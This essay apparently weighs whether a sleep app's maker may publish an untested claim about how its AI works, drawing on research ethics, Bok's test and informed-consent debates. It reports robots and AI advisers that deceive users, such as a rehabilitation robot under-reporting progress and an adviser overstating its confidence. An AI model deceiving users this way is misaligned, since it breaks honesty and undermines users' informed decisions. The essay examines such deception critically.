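| Rehabilitation robot | Getting patients past what they believe they can do | Reporting less movement than the patient has made | Patients can't measure their own movements exactly |
| Body-clock line | Getting users to follow the advice, and selling the app | A sentence about typing | Users can't inspect the network |

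The robot is the most persuasive of these. In Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar describes a version in which a patient moves an arm by 10 degrees one day. The next day the patient reaches 10 degrees again, but the robot reports 9. The patient thinks the previous day's result must be within reach, tries harder and gets to 11. There is some evidence that this works. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, cites a study in which a system that under-reported patients' effort got them to try harder and improved their rehabilitation. It also cites a study in which people made better decisions with an AI adviser that exaggerated its confidence than with one that reported it truthfully.

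Motive, means and opportunity explain how a deception comes about. To judge whether it is acceptable, Adar looks at who benefits. A deception is malevolent if it benefits the system's owner at the user's expense, like an advertisement that tricks people into clicking on it. Adar also told Vice that it matters who chose the goal. A map that exaggerates journey times is probably acceptable if its users want to become more punctual, but questionable if the company has decided for them that they ought to be. Still, Adar thinks honesty is generally the best policy, partly because users may discover the deception.

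The body-clock line meets these standards fairly well, since people who download a sleep app have chosen to try to sleep better, and the app helps them do it.

### Whether users would agree to it

One objection is that deception bypasses the user's judgment. A company that gives someone a false reason to go to bed at 10:40 gets the decision it wants by misinforming them, whereas a true reason would leave the decision to them. This is objectionable even if they sleep well. The dummy lift button hardly affects anyone's decisions, but users may read the body-clock line while deciding whether to let the app record their typing.

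The best reply is that users would agree to the deception if someone could ask them. Hsu and colleagues understand benevolent deception as deception that the user wants. They imagine a social media platform that quietly ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, who might endorse this for the sake of their health. They also cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of people thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2018) goes further and describes designers and users as performing a kind of magic together and sharing responsibility for the illusion.

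But unlike most readers of a product description, a magician's audience knows there is a trick. The people in the survey were also judging a doctor who was certain of helping a particular patient, whereas the company knows only that its app helps on average. Hsu and colleagues themselves think fake controls on social media are rarely ethical, because users want different things and a single deception can't suit them all. The sleep app has the same problem, because all its users read the same sentence.

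Deception is easier to defend when the people deceived can't exercise the judgment it bypasses. Pacific Standard describes a bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf where no bus stops. Residents with dementia who wander off to find their way home wait there until someone invites them back inside. The sleep app's users can make their own decisions, so deceiving them is harder to defend.

### Who judges the benefit

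By definition, benevolent deception also benefits the developer, so the developer is a poor judge of whether it is benevolent. The Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, reports a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed dummy thermostats. These reportedly cut service calls by more than 75%, though some workers may still have been cold. The only evidence given that workers benefited is a psychologist's opinion that the false sense of control is "mildly therapeutic".

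Even researchers with nothing to sell can be generous about what they count as a benefit. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) had 34 people with an average age of 69 sort pills while answering ten memory questions. A small robot made a happy or disappointed gesture after each answer. For half the participants, it made the happy gesture after some wrong answers. These people reported less frustration and less effort. They averaged 5.3 correct answers, compared with 6.6 for those given honest feedback, though the difference was not statistically significant. Shim and Arkin conclude that the deception helped. Less frustration is a real benefit, but less effort is an odd one in a task modelled on rehabilitation, where the arm robot's deception was meant to make patients try harder.

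Good intentions don't remove the problem. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that an AI system that can model what people believe could manipulate them for some greater good without anyone intending harm. The sleep company could do this by accident. If it tested 20 stories and kept the one that got the most people to follow the advice, it would be selecting for persuasiveness, whether or not the advice was good.

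The company can fairly reply that it isn't suspicious for both sides to gain. Doctors and personal trainers earn money by helping people, and some of them hide things from their clients, as when a trainer covers the treadmill's display so the client runs faster. If the company's own judgment is the problem, it can ask an independent reviewer to measure the benefit. This is a good reply, but the reviewer could still miss the harm. Someone with an undiagnosed sleep disorder who follows the app's advice every night will look like a success in the company's records. The reviewer would have to decide in advance to look for such people.

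### What users do when the system fails

False beliefs about a mechanism can mislead people when something goes wrong, but they don't always. The telephone callers were wrong about why they had reached a stranger, yet they correctly hung up and redialed. A defender of benevolent deception can say that a belief only has to lead to the right action.

The engineers could count on this because they knew what had gone wrong. The makers of a dummy button know that it isn't connected, and the robot's designers know how far the patient's arm has moved. They can work out what people will do with the false belief and whether it will hurt them. The sleep company can't, because it doesn't know the truth its story would replace. After a week of bad nights, a user who believes the story might decide that an app able to read their body clock would have noticed anything seriously wrong. If the company doesn't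 know how its app fails, it can't tell whether that user is mistaken.

The telephone deception also had drawbacks. Each misrouted call disturbed a stranger, and callers who kept getting wrong numbers would have assumed they had misdialed, so they would not have reported the fault.

### What happens when users find out

People who discover that a robot has deceived them usually trust it less. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite seven papers that found this and one in which discovery made no difference. In another study, trust fell when a robot merely suggested that it could lie. Users would probably blame the company, as Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports on a study in which people tended to hold a robot's developers or owners responsible for deceptions they found unacceptable.

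They did this especially when a robot concealed something about itself, such as the fact that it was recording. The legal scholar Danaher considers this the most worrying kind of robotic deception and calls it betrayal. The body-clock line mostly does the opposite by claiming an ability the app may lack. But it mentions only typing, and users who later learn the app also tracks their movement and phone use may well feel betrayed.

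Exposing a deception doesn't always drive users away. Journalists have written about dummy lift buttons for years, and people still use lifts. But passengers don't rely on the button for other information. The sleep company may later need its users to believe that the app works badly for night-shift workers, or that heavy snoring is a reason to see a doctor. If the company has had to retract its body-clock explanation, users have less reason to believe what it tells them, and they may also doubt a competitor whose explanation is true.

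The company could be embarrassed even if nobody discovers the true mechanism, because the engineers' test results are on file and show that it published a conjecture as a fact. The colleague may overlook this and think exposure is unlikely because nobody knows whether the line is false.

### Defending the practice in public

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test in *Lying* (1978) that deals with both the biased judge and the risk of exposure. Would-be deceivers should first look for an honest way to achieve the same thing. If they find none, they should set out the moral reasons for and against the lie and ask whether reasonable people, including some who take the point of view of the deceived, would accept their justification if they gave it in public.

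Bok's test requires deceivers to be able to defend the general practice, but not to announce each lie, which would defeat the purpose. A rehabilitation clinic might meet this test. It could tell patients that the robot sometimes under-reports their progress to encourage them, and many would probably agree to this. The deception could still work because patients wouldn't know which readings were false.

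The sleep company would have to defend a policy like "We sometimes tell users how our AI works without having checked, if we think it will help them sleep." Users who knew of this policy would have good reason to discount the body-clock line, which would then lose much of its effect. The company could keep the effect only by hiding the policy from the people it is supposed to benefit, and would struggle to find a justification they would accept.

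Surveys give a rough idea of what deception the public would tolerate. Melo Cruz and colleagues asked three groups of about 80 Americans whether a person or a robot should deceive someone who was learning a task. Between 67% and 86% of answers opposed deception when the task was dangerous, such as an older person sorting their own medicines. For a board game, between 51% and 71% accepted deception, such as letting the other player win. The researchers caution that the situations differed in more than risk. Bok's test also depends on reasons, not on how many people approve. But if people do care mainly about the stakes, this poses a problem for the company. The app is closer to the board game for most users and closer to the medicines for a few, and the company can't tell which users are which.

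### The opposite extreme

If raising trust with a false story is wrong, a company might instead lower trust on purpose. In *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*, Pinhanez (2021) proposes that designers disclose how uncertain an AI system's results are, include features that make users doubt them, and leave out any explanation that increases users' trust.

Pinhanez argues against explaining AI systems to most users, on the grounds that neural networks imitate the human ability to see that things are similar. People can hardly explain this ability, and the examples they label for training reflect judgments they can't explain either. An accurate explanation would therefore consist of distances and correlations that mean little to most users, while a readable one would make them too confident. Pinhanez makes an exception for professionals who build or approve AI systems and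 for auditors and regulators, who can use technical explanations.

The rule about uncertainty is sensible and often easy to follow. Pinhanez asked Google for the size of the world economy and got about $85 trillion in English but $226 trillion in Portuguese, because the Portuguese answer gave the world's total wealth. Google could have warned users by introducing the wealth figure as "a related answer". The rule about explanations would stop the company from publishing the body-clock line, but it would also forbid a true and tested explanation that raised trust.

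Deliberately making users distrust a system can also mislead them. Pinhanez suggests showing users a system's mistakes, and cites a study in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors preferred a human forecaster even when they had evidence that the algorithm was better. Seeing mistakes therefore reduces trust, but it can also make people choose the worse option. The sleep app adds 22 minutes a night on average, so if the company scares users off with a list of the app's worst suggestions, they will probably sleep less. Pinhanez was writing when GPT-3 could say that a blade of grass has one eye, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. Users who distrust a system without considering how good it is at the task at hand are as badly calibrated as users who trust it blindly.

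### Working out the break-even point

The colleague might answer all these objections by saying that more people would sleep better. A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for this argument to hold. Suppose 1,000 people read the body-clock line and 700 of them follow the advice, when only 600 would have followed it without an explanation. Of the extra 100 people, 96 sleep better. The other 4 have untreated sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and they put off seeing a doctor because they trust the app.

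If each of the 96 gains *g* and each of the 4 suffers harm *h*, the line does more good than harm only if

96*g* > 4*h*, or *h* < 24*g*

So the harm to each person whose care is delayed must be less than 24 times the gain to each person who sleeps better. In general, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of the extra followers who have the disorder, so it falls from 49 when *p* is 2% to 9 when *p* is 10%. The company could estimate *p* by screening a sample of its users.

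The average harm from delayed treatment, *h*, would be much harder to estimate from a trial. Let one unit be the value of sleeping ten minutes longer every night for six months, and suppose that each of the 96 gains one unit. If delayed treatment does 15 units of harm to each of the 4 people, through tiredness and poorer health, the line has a net benefit of 96 − 60 = 36 units. Now suppose that one in every 100 people with delayed treatment falls asleep at the wheel, and that the crash does 2,000 units of harm. This raises the average harm by 20 units to 35, and the line then has a net harm of 44 units. A trial with 1,300 readers of the line would include about five people with delayed treatment, so it would have only about a 5% chance of recording such a crash.

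The calculation also leaves out the other 900 readers, who would have made the same decision without the line. The company deceives them and they get nothing in return. The calculation treats a benefit to 96 people as making up for harm to 4 others, who never agreed to the exchange. It ignores both the loss of trust if people discover the deception and the objection that deceiving people is wrong even when it helps them.

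### Comparing the story with an honest text

The calculation so far compares showing the line with giving no explanation. The fair comparison is with an honest text, as in the company's trial. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, ask designers of humanlike machines to consider whether a deception is socially appropriate, ethically permissible and functionally necessary, and often it isn't necessary.

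The designer Dan Turner gives an example in *Design, White Lies & Ethics*, published in A List Apart, from his work on an app through which neighbours offer each other lifts. The summary screen showed the start and end of the journey but no route, because drivers would choose their own. People testing the app hesitated over this screen for 14.8 seconds on average. When Turner drew in a route that the driver might not take, a second group needed only 8 seconds. The tests were small and informal, and the second group was also faster on the screens that hadn't changed. Readers of the article quickly suggested a dashed line to show that the route was tentative, and Turner planned to add a note that the actual route may vary. Nobody had tested whether these would work as well, but either would give people the line they expected without misleading them.

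For the sleep app, if each delay in treatment costs 15 units, the line's net benefit depends on how many of the extra 100 people an honest text would also have persuaded:

| Persuaded by an honest text too | Extra people who gain because of the line | Extra people whose care is delayed | Net benefit of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 4 | 36 units |
| 75 | 24 | 1 | 9 units |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 units |

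The break-even ratio is still 24 in the middle row, because the line persuades the same mix of people as before. But the benefit to weigh against the deception is much smaller. If the honest text persuades 75 people, the company would be misleading all 1,000 readers for a net gain of 9 units. If it persuades all 100, the deception gains nothing, and even a slight loss of trust would count against it.

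## What psychology learned from deceiving its participants

The colleague could also cite psychology as a precedent, arguing that if a useful experiment can justify deceiving people, perhaps a useful app can too. University committees do sometimes let psychologists lie to the participants in their experiments because the results are useful. But psychologists got this permission only after a long argument, and it comes with conditions.

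### Milgram, Baumrind and Kelman

In 1963 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment with 40 men who thought they were taking part in a study of memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other man was working for Milgram. Many participants sweated, trembled and protested, but 26 of the 40 continued to the maximum voltage as the experimenter urged them on.

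The psychologist Diana Baumrind argued in 1964 that people who come to a laboratory expect the experimenter to look after them, and that Milgram had used this trust to put them through serious distress. She thought they might think worse of themselves afterwards and find it harder to trust people in authority. Milgram answered the same year that nobody had foreseen so much distress and that his staff had told participants after the experiment that the shocks weren't real. In a later questionnaire, 84% said they were glad to have taken part, and about 1% said they were sorry.

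The questionnaire is some evidence against lasting harm. It doesn't resolve Baumrind's complaint about trust, because people can be glad of an experience that nobody had the right to put them through. The sleep company's defence would have the same weakness if it relied on a survey of satisfied users.

In 1967, Herbert Kelman worried that psychologists were deceiving participants more and more often, and that participants would learn to distrust them. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, quote his conclusion that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". Kelman also feared that students were growing up without knowing that experiments could be run without deception.

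### The rules psychologists now follow

The American Psychological Association (APA) deals with deception in Standard 8.07 of its ethics code, which has three clauses:

- Clause (a) allows deception only if the study's "significant prospective scientific, educational, or applied value" justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible.
- Clause (b) forbids psychologists to deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, however valuable it is.
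- Clause (c) requires them to explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let people withdraw their data.

Clause (b) would have stopped Milgram, at least once the first few participants had shown how distressing the experiment was.

Standard 8.08 covers *debriefing*, which means telling participants afterwards what was done and correcting any false beliefs the study gave them. Psychologists must promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons, but must then reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the study has harmed a participant, they must try to limit the harm.

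This version of the code took effect in 2017, and the APA is rewriting it. *Ethics Committee Presents*, from the programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, lists a session on the "current draft". A December 2024 draft kept the main limits on deception but no longer required a study's value to be "significant".

American researchers who receive federal money must also follow the Common Rule, a regulation that normally requires informed consent. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists four conditions under which a review board can approve a study that leaves out part of the usual information. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without it, and researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards whenever possible.

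Universities add their own conditions. In *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), the University of Arizona tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The University of Maine has a similar rule in its *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance*. A researcher may therefore hide the hypothesis, but not that the experiment is unpleasant.

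### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule. If such a study involves deception, participants must agree to take part after being told that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it. With this *authorized deception*, people know that something will be misdescribed, but not what. The provision, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the online text of the regulation, covers only interventions that are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone.

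A federal advisory committee worked through some examples in a guide published by HHS (2017), the US health department:

| Study | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant customers agree to a survey, knowing that they will learn some details only afterwards. Some of them see a suggested service charge. | Yes | It is brief and harmless, and they agreed to be kept partly in the dark. |
| Students use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding some aims and methods. A "date" who works for the researchers rejects every one of them. | No | Many would feel ashamed or humiliated. |
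| Nursing-home patients agree to hear music every night for two weeks. | No | Music is harmless, but two weeks is not brief. |
| Health-club members wear a Fitbit that counts their steps. | No | A device collects the data, and the exemption covers only people's own responses and audio or video recordings. |

The committee thinks "brief" means a few hours at most, all on the same day. If the Common Rule applied to the sleep company, a board would have to review its trial of the body-clock line for the same reasons as in the music and Fitbit examples, since people would see the line for months while their phones recorded their movements. The case of the students with the dating app shows that advance agreement isn't enough either, because someone who agrees to an unspecified deception hasn't agreed to be humiliated.

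The exemption is weaker than the APA code on debriefing, which the committee advises researchers only to consider "as appropriate". A participant might therefore authorize a deception and never find out what it was.

### Four defences of deception

Hertwig and Ortmann examined four arguments that psychologists have used to defend deception. The first is that deception has become rarer. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the share of articles involving deception rose from about half in 1965 to 73% in 1978. It had dropped to about 30% by 1989, then settled between a third and two-fifths in the 1990s. In the 2002 issues of the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Hertwig and Ortmann found deception in 63 of 117 studies, or 53%. In marketing research, deception rose from 43% of studies to 56% between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

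These counts come from different researchers who used different definitions, so small differences between them mean little. The decline in social psychology still looks real, and the methods have become milder. By 2002 researchers rarely hired actors, but bogus devices had become almost standard, so sham AI continues a long tradition. But the APA code treats deception as a last resort, and it is hard to believe that half of the studies in a journal had no alternative.

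The second defence is that participants don't mind. Larry Christensen concluded in a 1988 review that people do not feel harmed and do not seem to object to being misled, and Allan Kimmel reached a similar view in 1998. In some studies that support this view, deceived participants enjoyed themselves more than other participants and thought they had learned more. But in an experiment by Allen, only the people who had been deceived rated the experiment as worthless and said they were annoyed. Hertwig and Ortmann also noticed that Christensen's review left out his own earlier experiments, in which people who knew they had been manipulated tried to resist manipulation the next time.

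They call the evidence mixed, partly because "deception" covers everything from a harmless cover story to Milgram's fake shocks. They also suggest that people who don't resent deception may have expected it. If so, a company shouldn't be reassured when its users don't mind learning that it invented an explanation, since they may never have trusted it.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Kimmel also argued that suspicious participants behave much like trusting ones. Hertwig and Ortmann checked this against 14 conformity studies, which test whether people go along with a group that is obviously wrong. In ten of the studies, people who suspected a trick conformed less, and the effects that could be calculated were medium to large. In the other four, suspicion made no significant difference.

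These comparisons don't establish that suspicion reduces conformity. The researchers usually asked about suspicion at the end, so people who had resisted the group may have become suspicious because they disagreed with it. Independent-minded people may also be both harder to fool and less likely to conform.

Experiments in which the researchers planted the suspicion avoid this problem, and their results were less uniform. People who got a detailed tip-off, or were told outright that the experimenter would deceive them, often behaved differently, but those who heard only that some deception might occur generally behaved like people who got no warning. This is encouraging for authorized deception, which relies on that kind of general warning.

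A more recent study supports Kimmel. In *The importance of being honest?*, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) found little sign that suspicion changes how participants behave, and concluded that deception may not damage the pool of research volunteers. The Psychonomic Society's article on the study described the evidence as welcome but said it was a bit early to campaign against bans on deception.

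The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that 40% of trusting participants conform but only 20% of suspicious ones do. If a quarter of the participants are suspicious, 35% will conform overall. Suspicion halves conformity among suspicious participants, as Hertwig and Ortmann would expect, but lowers the overall rate by only five percentage points, which Kimmel might fairly call small.

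A single incident shows how distrust caused by one study could affect people's behavior outside it. During a mock-jury experiment in the 1980s, one of six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five wondered whether it was staged, and two looked around for hidden observers while they helped. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course, where staged emergencies are a standard example.

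But Kelman's prediction did not come true, and psychologists can still run experiments. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that this is because psychologists keep replacing the people they deceive. In a 1989 survey of 242 American psychology departments, 93% recruited participants from introductory courses, which bring in new students every year. Some laboratories also exclude people who have been in a deceptive study before. The sleep company can't keep replacing the people it would deceive, because they are users it wants to keep for years.

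### Why economists don't do it

Some psychologists argue that certain questions can't be studied without deception. People who know that an experiment is about conformity will try not to conform, and emergencies are too rare for researchers to wait for real ones. This is the most persuasive of the four defences, and Hertwig and Ortmann discuss it without trying to settle it. But they point out that even in 1964, 20% of conformity studies in four leading journals did not use deception. Economists also run many of the same games and gambling experiments as psychologists, and tell participants the truth.

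Experimental economists must avoid deceiving participants if they hope to publish. They want people to respond to the money on offer in the experiment and not to a suspected trick. They also treat participants' trust as a shared resource. A researcher who deceives people gets a cheaper or quicker study, but everyone else who recruits from the same students is left with less trusting participants. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015) calls this the "argument from public bads" and considers it the most convincing argument for the ban, though it criticises the ban as inconsistent.

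*Second-guessing the Experimenter in Experimental Economics* (2008) tested the argument for banning deception in experiments. The researchers deceived some participants, told them so, and invited them back for another study. The deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they played. The researchers took this as qualified support for the ban.

However, students surveyed by Charness and colleagues were largely unaware that economics laboratories ban deception, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's article on the survey. The ban may still prevent bad experiences, but it can't do much for economists' reputation among students who haven't heard of it.

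AI companies also share users' trust, since one company's untested story can make users doubt a competitor's true one. Each company keeps the extra sales from its own story but bears only a small part of the lost trust. Economists don't expect researchers with similar incentives to judge fairly whether a deception is worth it.

### Simulated AI and a false accuracy figure

Much of the research on how people respond to AI also depends on deception. Collins (2026) describes in *The AI behind the curtain* how researchers often write the "AI's" answers themselves. In one experiment by Buçinca and others, participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. The AI that advised them was simulated. The researchers set it to identify the most important ingredient correctly 75% of the time, to control which mistakes it made and how often. In another study,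 human workers played the part of chatbots.

Using a fake AI has a real advantage, because researchers can't choose which mistakes a trained model makes. But as Collins points out, the results apply to real AI only if participants believed in the fake one and it behaved like a real one, and researchers rarely check. When Kloft and colleagues did ask, fewer than half of their participants had fully believed in the fake AI. Several results relevant to the body-clock line have this weakness, including those from Eiband and colleagues' mock-up of a nutrition app.

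Other researchers use a real model and misdescribe it. To study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, Rastogi and others told participants that their AI was 85% accurate and picked practice examples on which it was. Its true accuracy was 70.8% on the training data and 66.5% on the test data. In the main task the researchers also reversed some of its predictions, so that only 58.3% of the ones participants saw were correct, rather than the 85% they had been led to expect.

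Rastogi and colleagues defend the figure as realistic, because an AI system can do worse in use than it did in development, leaving people with misplaced trust. Collins replies that the experiment then can't show anchoring, because people who have heard that an AI is right 85% of the time, and have just seen it be right that often, are sensible to stick to its advice.

The experiment shows how easily favourable examples can back up a false number, and the sleep company could do the same by showing customers only the evenings on which its advice worked. Rastogi and colleagues' defence would not help the company, because researchers may create misplaced trust in order to study it, whereas the company would only be misleading its customers.

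Most of these experiments take place online, which makes debriefing harder. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that even psychologists who oppose a complete ban regard deception as a last resort that needs a very good justification. Part of the usual justification is that the false belief won't last. In a laboratory, the experimenter can explain the deception before the participant leaves. An online participant can close the browser before seeing the explanation and go on believing that an AI read their stress through a webcam or that a model was 85% accurate. The people who leave early may also be the ones the study upset most.

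Researchers can reduce the problem by sending the explanation through the website that recruited the participants, though they can't make anyone read it. Honest debriefing also makes participants more suspicious of the next researcher, and many online participants take part in one study after another.

### Whether the permission extends to products

Companies have never had to ask an ethics committee before writing an advertisement. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, complains that researchers already answer to stricter standards on deception than lawyers, politicians and journalists do. The colleague could therefore object to applying any of these rules to a sleep app. But the colleague cited research as a precedent, and the company can't use that precedent to justify deceiving people without meeting the conditions that made deception acceptable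 in research.

A deceptive experiment is supposed to meet a scientific need by finding something out, but the company learns nothing by leaving the body-clock line in the app. The APA code also accepts "applied value", but this refers to the value of a study, whose findings other people can use after the deception is over. The colleague might cite better sleep as applied value, but that doesn't fit the code's meaning because the line produces no findings and has no end date.

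Psychologists can sometimes justify deception by arguing that an honest experiment would destroy the behaviour they want to observe. The company could tell users something true, such as the app's inputs or the result of its trial, and nothing suggests that reading this would harm their sleep. Hertwig and Ortmann propose that journal editors make researchers explain why they can't use the honest methods that others have used. The approver could likewise ask the colleague why the company can't use an honest explanation.

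Under the Common Rule, a risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. The colleague can reasonably argue that the app meets this standard, because bad advice about sleep is common in daily life and most users will come to no harm. But researchers can screen out people with sleep apnoea, monitor the other participants and stop after an hour, whereas anyone can download the app and nobody checks whether users are putting off seeing a doctor.

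A bigger obstacle is that the university rules forbid researchers from using deception to get people to join a study they would otherwise have refused. The body-clock line exists partly to persuade people to use the app and let it record their typing, so it would mislead them about the kind of thing researchers have to be honest about.

A review board under the Common Rule has at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other connection to the institution, and members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. By contrast, the person who approves an AI system's explanation works for the company that will profit from it. Outside review is the easiest safeguard for a company to add, since it could pay an independent board to review the text. Hertwig and Ortmann warn that review has not kept deception rare in psychology,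 where the researcher who wants to use it still makes the first judgment, but a board would at least ask about honest alternatives.

The comparison with research fails most clearly at debriefing. Psychologists debrief participants after collecting the data, when they no longer need the deception. The company's claim would work only for as long as users believed it. If the company told them after six months that nobody had tested the claim, it would lose the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception. Users who had already deleted the app would miss the correction, just as online participants miss the debriefing when they close the browser early.

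**Withdrawal.** Users can delete the app whenever they like, which protects them at least as well as a participant's right to walk out. But a participant who learns of the deception at the debriefing can also withdraw their data, while a user who is never told has no reason to ask for this. Neither can undo the decisions they made while deceived, and a user may have made far more of them.

The permission to deceive research participants doesn't cover psychologists' own products either. The APA code has a separate standard against false or deceptive statements, and the December 2024 draft would require psychologists to describe the scientific basis of their services accurately. The draft would also forbid both "reckless" and knowingly false public statements about their work. A psychologist who sold the sleep app would have trouble defending the body-clock line under that wording, even if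 they sincerely believed it.

The permission could cover the trial of the line. An independent board could review the plan and ask the company to exclude people with signs of a sleep disorder. Volunteers could agree in advance that some of what they read about how the app works may be incomplete or untrue, and the experiments with general warnings suggest that this wouldn't spoil the results. The company would have to be honest about which data it recorded, because that could affect whether people joined. At the end, it would tell everyone which text they had seen and that the body-clock claim was only a guess, and let them withdraw their data. If the line helped people sleep, the company would have learned something worth publishing, but it would still need another justification for showing the line to customers.

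## Asking what informed consent requires

Volunteers in that trial would know that some of what they read might be untrue. Customers would not know this, though they do agree to something when they install the app and let it record their typing. The colleague could argue that this is enough consent, because nobody forces them and the app does help. Doctors and ethicists have long had a similar argument about how much patients must know before their agreement to a treatment counts as consent.

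A patient gives *informed consent* by deliberately authorising a treatment that they substantially understand, while substantially free of other people's control. In *Placebo treatments, informed consent and 'the grip of a false picture'*, Glackin traces the principle to an American court case, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford*. The doctor must disclose what matters to the decision and make sure the patient understands it.

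Disclosure doesn't have to be complete. In *The duty to be Well-informed*, Blease follows the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in asking for adequate information, meaning information that fairly represents current medical knowledge and is relevant to the choice. Users of a sleep app are deciding what to do about their health, so it is reasonable to hold the company to something like this standard, even though installing an app is less serious than surgery and users seldom do more than tap "I agree".

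### Whether the mechanism matters to the decision

Doctors rarely explain how drugs work. Glackin points out that patients who take ibuprofen don't hear about cyclo-oxygenase, the enzyme it blocks, and nobody thinks this weakens their consent. Most patients couldn't use the information. By the same reasoning, the sleep company could give users its trial result, say nothing about how the network works, and still get valid consent.

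Patients do hear about some consequences of the mechanism, though. Blocking that enzyme also weakens the stomach's protection against its own acid, so patients get warnings about bleeding from doctors and leaflets. A patient who knows the warning can decide well without knowing about the enzyme. The sleep company doesn't know how its app works, so it can't work out warnings from the mechanism. It therefore has more reason to tell users what it hasn't tested, such as how the app performs for people who work nights.

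Glackin uses the ibuprofen example to defend the more controversial practice of giving patients placebos without telling them. The doctor would say that the pill may help and that nobody knows exactly how it works. Both statements are true if placebos help, as Glackin assumes for the sake of argument. Some patients would refuse the pill if they knew it was inert, but Glackin thinks they would be wrongly assuming that a treatment acting on the mind can't affect the body. He argues that true information can make people less informed when they already believe something false. He imagines a traveller in Edinburgh who has always read maps upside down and thinks London is to the north. If a passer-by truthfully tells the traveller which way north is, the traveller will end up further from London.

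The obvious remedy is to tell the traveller that London is to the south. A doctor could likewise explain that inert pills sometimes help. A patient who hears only that nobody knows exactly how the pill works will assume it contains a drug, and the doctor knows it doesn't. Patients may also have sensible reasons to refuse an inert pill, such as wanting to try something else first.

Even if Glackin is right, the argument only covers leaving out the mechanism, and the body-clock line gives one. Blease quotes Beauchamp and Childress's warning that "even a single false belief can invalidate a patient's or subject's consent". This can only apply to beliefs that make a difference to the decision, since someone who is wrong about who invented a drug can still consent to taking it.

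The colleague's case for the line was that it would get more people to follow the app's advice. If it does, it matters to their decision, and the company has given them an untested reason for making it. Their consent is intact if the line doesn't change what anyone does, but then the line loses most of its supposed benefit. The colleague could still say that it comforts people without changing their decisions, but comfort is a much smaller benefit than better sleep.

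### The chemical imbalance

The closest precedent in medicine is the idea that depression is a "chemical imbalance" that drugs correct, usually a shortage of serotonin, which carries signals between brain cells. Like the body-clock line, this is a claim about how a treatment works, and there is separate evidence about the treatment's outcomes.

Researchers first suggested a link between low serotonin and depression in the 1960s (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, *The serotonin theory of depression*, 2022). The idea became widely known in the 1990s with the arrival of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac, which slow the reabsorption of serotonin by brain cells. The psychiatrist James Murrough acknowledges that drug companies coined the phrase "chemical imbalance" to market these drugs (*Finding a Balance in the Chemical Imbalance Theory*, Psychiatric News, 2023).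 Surveys suggest that at least 80% of the public now consider it established that a chemical imbalance causes depression.

Advertising can't be the whole explanation. Blease notes that the belief is also widespread in the United Kingdom, which forbids advertising prescription drugs to the public. The word "antidepressant" may have helped spread the belief, since it suggests a drug that treats the cause of depression as an antibiotic treats the cause of an infection. The story is also easy to remember and implies that patients are not to blame.

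A drug that raises serotonin can relieve depression even if a shortage of serotonin didn't cause it, though people often infer the cause from the treatment. Aspirin relieves headaches, for example, but a shortage of aspirin doesn't cause them. Murrough says that Prozac raises serotonin between brain cells within 30 minutes but patients take weeks to feel better, so the shortage explanation is also missing a step.

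Moncrieff and colleagues looked for direct evidence in an *umbrella review*, a review of earlier reviews. They included 17 studies covering six areas of serotonin research. Pooled studies of up to 1,002 people found no link between depression and levels of a breakdown product of serotonin. A genetic study of 115,257 people found no link between depression and a gene that affects how cells reabsorb serotonin. When other researchers temporarily lowered people's serotonin with a drink lacking tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin, most healthy volunteers felt no worse. Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that there was no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression.

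Many psychiatrists thought this went too far. In *A leaky umbrella has little value*, Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023) complained that the review played down results that counted against its conclusion. In people who had recovered from depression and were taking no antidepressants, the drink without tryptophan lowered mood by 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. The effect was still 1.06 standard deviations without one extreme result, although several of the studies came from the same research group. The review also left out pooled evidence that depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood.

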